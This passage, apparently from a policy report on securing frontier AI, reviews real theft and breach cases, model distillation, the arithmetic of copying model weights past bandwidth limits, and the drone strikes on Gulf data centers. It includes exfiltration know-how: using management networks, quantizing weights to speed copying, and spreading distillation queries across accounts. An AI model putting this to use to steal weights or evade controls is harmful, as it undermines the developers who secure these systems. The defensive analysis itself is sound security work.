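On October 19, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese startup program MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so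 the sanctions add little to the evidence from the trial. The State Department also accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in the theft or benefiting from it, but that accusation is against a company, not a government.

On the available evidence, Ding resembles RAND's level 3 insider, who acts alone. He used a company laptop and a simple file conversion, and he advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to investors. An agent backed by a foreign intelligence service would probably be more careful. Google's difficulty in catching Ding therefore suggests that companies would find a professional even harder to catch, though his case can't show how well stronger defenses would work against one.

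### Break-ins over the network

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public account, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), reprints a New York Times article that relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

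Keeping the weights on an isolated system would not have prevented this loss. OpenAI would also have had to move its technical conversations onto a protected network, which would have made it somewhat less convenient for researchers to discuss work wherever they were.

OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023. They also told the board, but not the public or the FBI, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They thought the intruder was acting privately, and they knew of no link to another state. They may have been right, but it's difficult to tell who a hacker works for, and the FBI might have had information that OpenAI lacked.

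After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. His argument for fortified laboratories therefore draws partly on experience inside a company that had lost secrets, but he is also in a dispute with that company.

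Workplace chat was still a weak point in 2026. In *AI #192*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that security testers gained access to Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in other companies' products, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on Slack. Although this was a test rather than a theft, it makes Hendrycks's warning about a single flaw in Slack more believable.

Criminals carried out more serious intrusions that October at Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, that provides AI tools to more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first breach on October 6. The hackers had used the company's internal credentials to reach customer accounts, and they stole billing information and digital keys that give people and programs access to other systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports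 that investigators blamed a well-known group that hacks for money.

The second breach began on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruders went through the provider to reach those machines and ran their own program on them. Guards at Fireworks' offices could not have stopped this, because the machines were on another company's premises and the intruders came in over a network. Even Notion, a software company that was only a customer of Fireworks, had to warn its own users.

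The first breach may have been the more serious one for AI models. In some cases the hackers also reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg. A partly built model contains weights, so this comes closer to weight theft than anything in the Ding or OpenAI cases. But access doesn't prove that the hackers copied the models, and nobody has publicly linked either breach to a state. If ordinary criminals could get this far into an AI supplier, a state's hackers presumably could too.

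### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into anything. In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. They send the teacher many questions and save its replies. They adjust the student's weights so that, given the same question, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's reply. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar questions much as the teacher would.

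AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper "student" models on the outputs of their own larger "teacher" models. The company can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it didn't output, which carry extra information. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so they need more examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival collects ten million answers of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000. They would take up about 40 gigabytes, one-fiftieth the size of a two-terabyte model. A limit on outbound data strict enough to protect the weights could still let all of these answers through, because the company has to send answers out to sell them.

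Distillation doesn't give a rival the teacher model's weights or reveal how its developers trained it or designed their chips. The rival also needs a capable model to start from and enough computing power to train it further. Distillation is therefore most useful to a rival that is already fairly close behind. It can save that rival much of the work of producing good training examples, particularly in fields such as programming, where solutions are hard to write but easy to check.

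In an April 2026 memo, the White House alleged that Chinese actors were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. It also committed to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web calls this an unusual arrangement between a government and private companies. thezvi separately mentions "massive fraudulent distillation" and a flaw in OpenAI's API that has since been fixed.

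An AI company may be able to show that a group of accounts sent millions of systematic questions, but it's harder to show who ultimately used the answers. As in Ding's case, a Chinese company copying a competitor to make money isn't the same as the Chinese government doing it. Even if a Chinese company did distill an American model, outsiders can't easily tell how much of its progress came from those answers and how much from its own research. China's commerce ministry credits the country's AI progress to long-term research and investment, though it was responding to the Zhisuan sanctions, not specifically to distillation.

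People also disagree about whether distillation counts as theft. A customer who pays for answers and then uses them in a way the contract forbids has broken the contract, which is less serious than breaking into a computer. Using fake identities or stolen accounts makes it more like theft. The distinction may not matter much to a company that loses its lead.

Companies can check who their customers are, limit each account's queries and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers, and a patient rival can spread its queries over more accounts. Keeping the best model inside an isolated facility would prevent outsiders from distilling it, as long as the company didn't sell access to it. But if the company kept selling a slightly weaker model, rivals could distill that one and gain most of the best model's abilities.

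### How little anyone knows about stolen weights

There is little public evidence that model weights are being stolen, though much of the argument for fortified AI sites concerns such theft. When Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies on September 30, 2026, Reuters reported that there were few known cases.

One possible explanation is that stealing weights is difficult, or that states have found easier ways to get what they want. Another is that thefts have happened and nobody has noticed or disclosed them. The OpenAI breach became public about 15 months after the company told its staff, and only because two people talked to a reporter. If there had been ten thefts, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be about a 35 percent chance that none had become public. If a foreign government ran a stolen model only on its own isolated computers, the victim would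 see very little evidence of the theft.

States may also have had less reason to steal the earlier models. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. If intelligence services agreed, they would have saved their most expensive operations for other targets. In that case, a lack of known thefts from that period is a poor guide to the risk for much more capable models.

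Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has said that Chinese spies are working inside AI laboratories. This is his own estimate, not the result of an investigation, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has criticized it. Ding's case shows that an employee with secret ties to Chinese companies could keep his access at Google for more than a year. It doesn't confirm Coxon's claim, because the court found no proof that Ding was working for the Chinese government.

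AI companies have limited ways to screen for such people when hiring. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from rejecting applicants because of their nationality, according to The Star. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said in 2024 that the company needed the best minds and would have to work out how to handle the risks of hiring them. By then, OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board and its new safety and security committee.

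Stricter checks on new employees might not have stopped Ding. He had been at Google for about three years when he started copying files, and the job offer from China arrived a few weeks later. He hid both of his Chinese companies from Google, so the SL5 draft's rules on foreign contacts and second jobs would have worked only if someone had checked whether he was telling the truth.

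## Which parts of a fortified site stop theft and which resist attack

A limit on outbound data could stop someone from sending out a whole model, but it wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding, who took documents, which are small files. Other measures, such as burying a data center, protect against attack and do almost nothing to prevent theft. Sorting the measures by purpose helps a company decide what to build and gives a suspicious rival something to check.

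### How long it takes to copy a model

Take a model with one trillion weights, also known as parameters. If each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send it in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days. (A megabit is an eighth of a megabyte, so this limit is eight times stricter than the one in the earlier examples.)

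A one-page description of a training method takes up about 3 kilobytes. At one megabit per second, it can be sent out in about a fortieth of a second. To delay that by 93 days, the company would have to limit outgoing data to one bit every five and a half minutes, which would make the system unusable. Even that limit wouldn't stop an employee from memorizing the page and leaving with the information.

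Code falls in between. A 50-megabyte codebase could be sent out in about seven minutes under the one-megabit-per-second limit, but nobody could memorize it. Blocking uploads and searching people for drives can therefore protect code even though a bandwidth limit can't.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because they are too large to memorize or pass on in conversation, and harder than small files to send out unnoticed. But a thief could send them over the separate networks that data centers use to manage their machines, so any limit on outgoing data has to cover those networks too. A thief could also shrink the file by rounding each parameter to four bits, which would cut the 93 days to about 46 but usually make the model somewhat worse.

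The company can't set the limit too low, because its own outgoing work has to fit under it. Making the theft take a full year would require a limit of about 250 kilobits per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second, which is more than enough for a small team. But Hendrycks imagined a company with 100,000 artificial researchers. If each sent 50 tokens per second out of the protected system, they would send a terabyte of text about every 14 hours. A limit that allowed this traffic would also let a thief copy out the model in the same time.

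The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests reducing the traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers, sending only combined results, or keeping the systems that need the most data inside the enclave. If these steps cut the traffic by 99 percent, a company could limit it so that stealing the model would take about 58 days.

The same terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which a guard could easily miss. There is a better chance of stopping the theft earlier, while the data is being copied. Software might refuse to write to the card, or a second person might notice the copying, which would take nearly three hours at 100 megabytes per second. The guard's job is also harder because some drives leave the enclave legitimately, carrying encrypted transfers too large for the limit, though a thief couldn't use the data on one of these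 drives without the key.

Bandwidth limits and exit checks can therefore protect weights, but keeping an idea secret depends on the people who know it.

### What each measure is for

The table sorts the main measures by whether they protect against theft, attack or both. "Attack" covers everything from an employee cutting a cable to a missile strike.

| Purpose | Measure | Reason | Doubtful point |
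|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Outbound bandwidth limit | Slows copying | Might also slow a saboteur's malware in reporting back |
| Theft | Emission shielding | Blocks signals that leak secrets | Can also keep out a damaging radio pulse |
| Theft | Exit searches | Find drives and papers on the way out | The same guards can look for explosives on the way in |
| Theft | Vetting | Keeps out people likely to pass on secrets | Also keeps out saboteurs |
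| Theft | Two-person rule | Makes secret copying harder | Also makes sabotage harder |
| Attack | Burial | Puts earth or rock between the machines and a bomb | Earth also weakens leaking signals |
| Attack | Blast walls | Absorb an explosion | Many owners already fear car bombs |
| Attack | Air defense | Shoots down or jams drones and missiles | A drone can also carry a camera or antenna |
| Attack | Spare power and cooling | Keep machines running when the normal supply fails | Ordinary outages justify some of it |
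| Both | Guarded perimeter | Stops thieves and saboteurs on foot | Does nothing against a missile |
| Both | Network isolation | Blocks remote copying and remote sabotage | An infected drive can still carry malware in |
| Both | Secrecy of layout | Hides which room to rob or bomb | The building itself is hard to hide |

Vetting and the two-person rule are the hardest measures to classify. They can't stop a missile, but they are among the best protections against an employee who wants to wreck a training run. They belong under theft here because a company that feared only spies would still want both. For the same reason, a rival that sees them learns little about whether the company also fears an attack.

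A deeply buried site has few entrances and leaks few signals, which helps keep spies out. A shielded room with one guarded door does the same job for much less money, so a government could believably give spies as its reason for building in a basement, but not for tunnelling under a mountain.

Some protections against theft make a site easier to disable. The SL5 draft says that AI chips may need to erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. This stops a thief who opens the chip from getting the data, but a saboteur could trigger the erasure. Requiring two people for every important command also slows the response to an emergency, when one of them may be at home.

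Backup copies create the same conflict. Keeping copies of a model in several distant places helps it survive bombing, but it also gives spies more places to steal it from, and they need only one copy. Under the SL5 draft, a copy running in a second building would need its own weight enclave, which the company would also have to guard.

The draft's building requirements depend on whether a company is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and AI systems acting against their developers. The draft doesn't list which requirements apply to which threat.

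The draft supports the idea that theft and attack call for different buildings, but it doesn't separate the two as neatly as the table does. It groups sabotage with the theft of algorithms, so a company might choose the stricter rules only to keep eavesdroppers from overhearing its researchers. A foreign analyst who learned that a company followed them therefore couldn't conclude that it was preparing for an attack.

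### The drone strikes on Gulf data centers

Ordinary data center security did not stop drone strikes in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on February 28, 2026. On March 1, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS first said only that "objects" had hit one of its buildings, in a notice that 404 Media quotes. The next day it attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026).

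The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that AWS has guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep out intruders, not missiles. None of these accounts describes anyone stealing data during the strikes, and a drone strike on a server does not give the attacker its data.

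AWS also had two protections that do help against attack, backup power and multiple zones, but both fell short. At one of the UAE sites, the fire department shut off the generators as well as the main supply while it fought the fire, so having generators in the same building didn't help. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of each other, so that the others can take over if one fails. In the UAE, the drones disabled two of the three zones.

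The disruption lasted much longer than early reports suggested. In early March the Associated Press described it as localized and limited, and AWS said repairs in the UAE were making progress. A second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April. In mid-September the company said it couldn't reactivate some of its data centers in the two countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). As of late October, AWS still hadn't restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

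Some customers lost data permanently. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports such losses in both countries. EnterpriseAM mentions them only in Bahrain, where AWS said it had tried every way of recovering data that customers hadn't moved before the region went offline. A distant copy would have saved that data. An AI company whose only copy of its best model was stored there would have lost the model too, which is a serious drawback of keeping very few copies.

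Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. If that was the motive, the attack was not meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A data center can become a target because of its customers or its owner's nationality, so its owner can have good reason to fear attack even if the threats in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) never materialize.

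### How the UAE responded

The UAE is now considering nearly every measure in the table's attack group. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the UAE will probably split a 5-gigawatt AI project, originally planned for one 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi, into a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering putting some of these sites underground and the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

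Reuters relied on six apparently anonymous sources and couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, is still going ahead at its original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

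Secrecy had already failed to protect the location of Stargate UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of where it was being built. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which says it wasn't publicly known. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centers are sprawling industrial structures that anyone can find on Google Maps. A company can still hide which hall holds the model weights or where the main cables run. That might stop a thief or a saboteur with a small bomb, but an attacker with enough drones can hit every hall.

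Spreading buildings across several sites has limits too. Iran has struck targets in several Gulf countries, so moving a building elsewhere in the UAE probably won't put it out of range. Dispersal mainly forces Iran to use more drones to do the same damage. It also makes theft harder to prevent, since each new site needs its own guards, shielding and vetted staff, and probably a link to the others. A government worried only about spies would therefore prefer a single campus.

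### What an outsider could check

This gives a rough test for the suspicion that protection against spies is a pretext. A government concerned only with theft has no reason to build deep tunnels, blast walls or air defenses, to scatter its data centers, or to store weeks of fuel and cooling water. If it says it fears only spies but takes these measures, it is probably hiding another purpose.

An outsider could see some of this. Digging a large tunnel takes years and moves a lot of earth, so a satellite would probably photograph the work long before anyone installed a chip. Thick outer walls are visible during construction. Interceptors need a clear view of the sky, though crews can move or cover the mobile ones. Outsiders can locate a jammer when it transmits. Dispersal is visible too, but a company might also spread out its sites to find enough electricity.

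Most protection against theft is indoors and much harder to check. Satellite images can't show whether a company limits outbound data, shields its rooms, vets its staff or searches them when they leave. A rival could verify these measures only through inspections or the kind of spying they are meant to prevent.

Burial is also the most informative feature because it is expensive. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, as saying that an underground bunker built to withstand nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. Hall estimated that construction would take over three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data center. He sells bunkers, so he has little reason to exaggerate their cost or construction time.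 His estimates also leave out the extra difficulty of cooling a large AI data center underground.

A shelter the size of a typical data center might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. That is a lot to spend on a cover story, but little compared with the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE. A government that thought an AI project would decide its future would probably accept the price, but the extra year or more of building might deter it, because a rival could finish first.

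Spare power is much less informative. AWS routinely gives its data centers duplicate power and water connections, and an AI company may build its own power plant because the local grid can't supply enough. The amount of stored fuel matters more, since a few hours' supply covers an ordinary outage, while several weeks' supply suggests that the owner expects someone to keep the power off. Outsiders may be able to count the fuel tanks, but they can't easily tell how full the tanks are.

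John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones that data centers already use blast-proof windows and vehicle barriers because their owners fear car bombs and smuggled explosives. Terrorists as well as states pose those threats, so a vehicle barrier is weak evidence that the owner expects a war.

The SL5 draft passes this test because a rival would see no evidence of hardening against attack at a company that built only what the draft requires. The Harrises' proposal wouldn't pass, but it isn't a pretext either, because they openly ask for protection against destruction.

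### When honest owners harden too

The test's main weakness is that it detects defensive preparations, which an innocent government may have good reason to make. The UAE's plans include tunnels, interceptors and dispersal, the clearest signs on the list. But those plans followed strikes on data centers in the UAE, and in November Iran resumed drone attacks on Bahrain, according to The New Arab's *Blasts rattle Bahrain as Iran attacks return*. The threat of attack is enough to explain why the UAE wants to put its computers underground, even if it has no secret plan to seek dominance.

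Even the Tehran Times, an unfriendly newspaper, attributes the changes to Iran's attacks in *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026). The article mocks the UAE for relying on American protection but doesn't accuse it of seeking superintelligence. It is unreliable on the details, since it presents several measures as settled when Reuters said officials were only considering them. It is still a small piece of evidence that an opponent can see hardening as a sign of fear.

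The strikes also make a bunker elsewhere less suspicious. In the earlier invented example, a buried data center raised Chinese analysts' estimate of an American bid for dominance from 20 to about 71 percent, because they thought a government not seeking dominance had only a 5 percent chance of building one. If news of the strikes leads them to put that chance at 30 percent, the bunker raises their estimate only to about 29 percent.

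Location also matters. Iranian drones have reached Bahrain and the UAE, so a bunker is easier to explain there than in the middle of the United States. An American company could still sincerely fear cheap sabotage like the act described to the Harrises, but that would justify guards and spare parts much better than building inside a mountain.

A nearby military base makes it harder to tell what a site's air defenses are meant to protect. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. Interceptors there might protect the base, the data center or both, and a photograph can't show which. The data center may get better air defense from being close to the base, but it is also close to something Iran already wants to hit.

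A rival could also miss hardening that matters. Network isolation blocks much covert sabotage but can't be seen from above. A government can bring in mobile interceptors in the last weeks before a breakthrough, when a rival has little time to react. An ordinary-looking building is therefore weak evidence that the project inside is vulnerable.

The test works best when the owner has already said what it fears. If a government names only spies, a tunnel doesn't fit its explanation. If it names drones, then interceptors and thick walls do fit, and a rival has to look for other signs of a bid for dominance, such as a refusal to discuss limits on automated AI research. Governments that expect to harden their sites could reduce suspicion by saying so before construction starts. Many won't want to, because describing the attack they fear would also show an enemy where they think they are weak.
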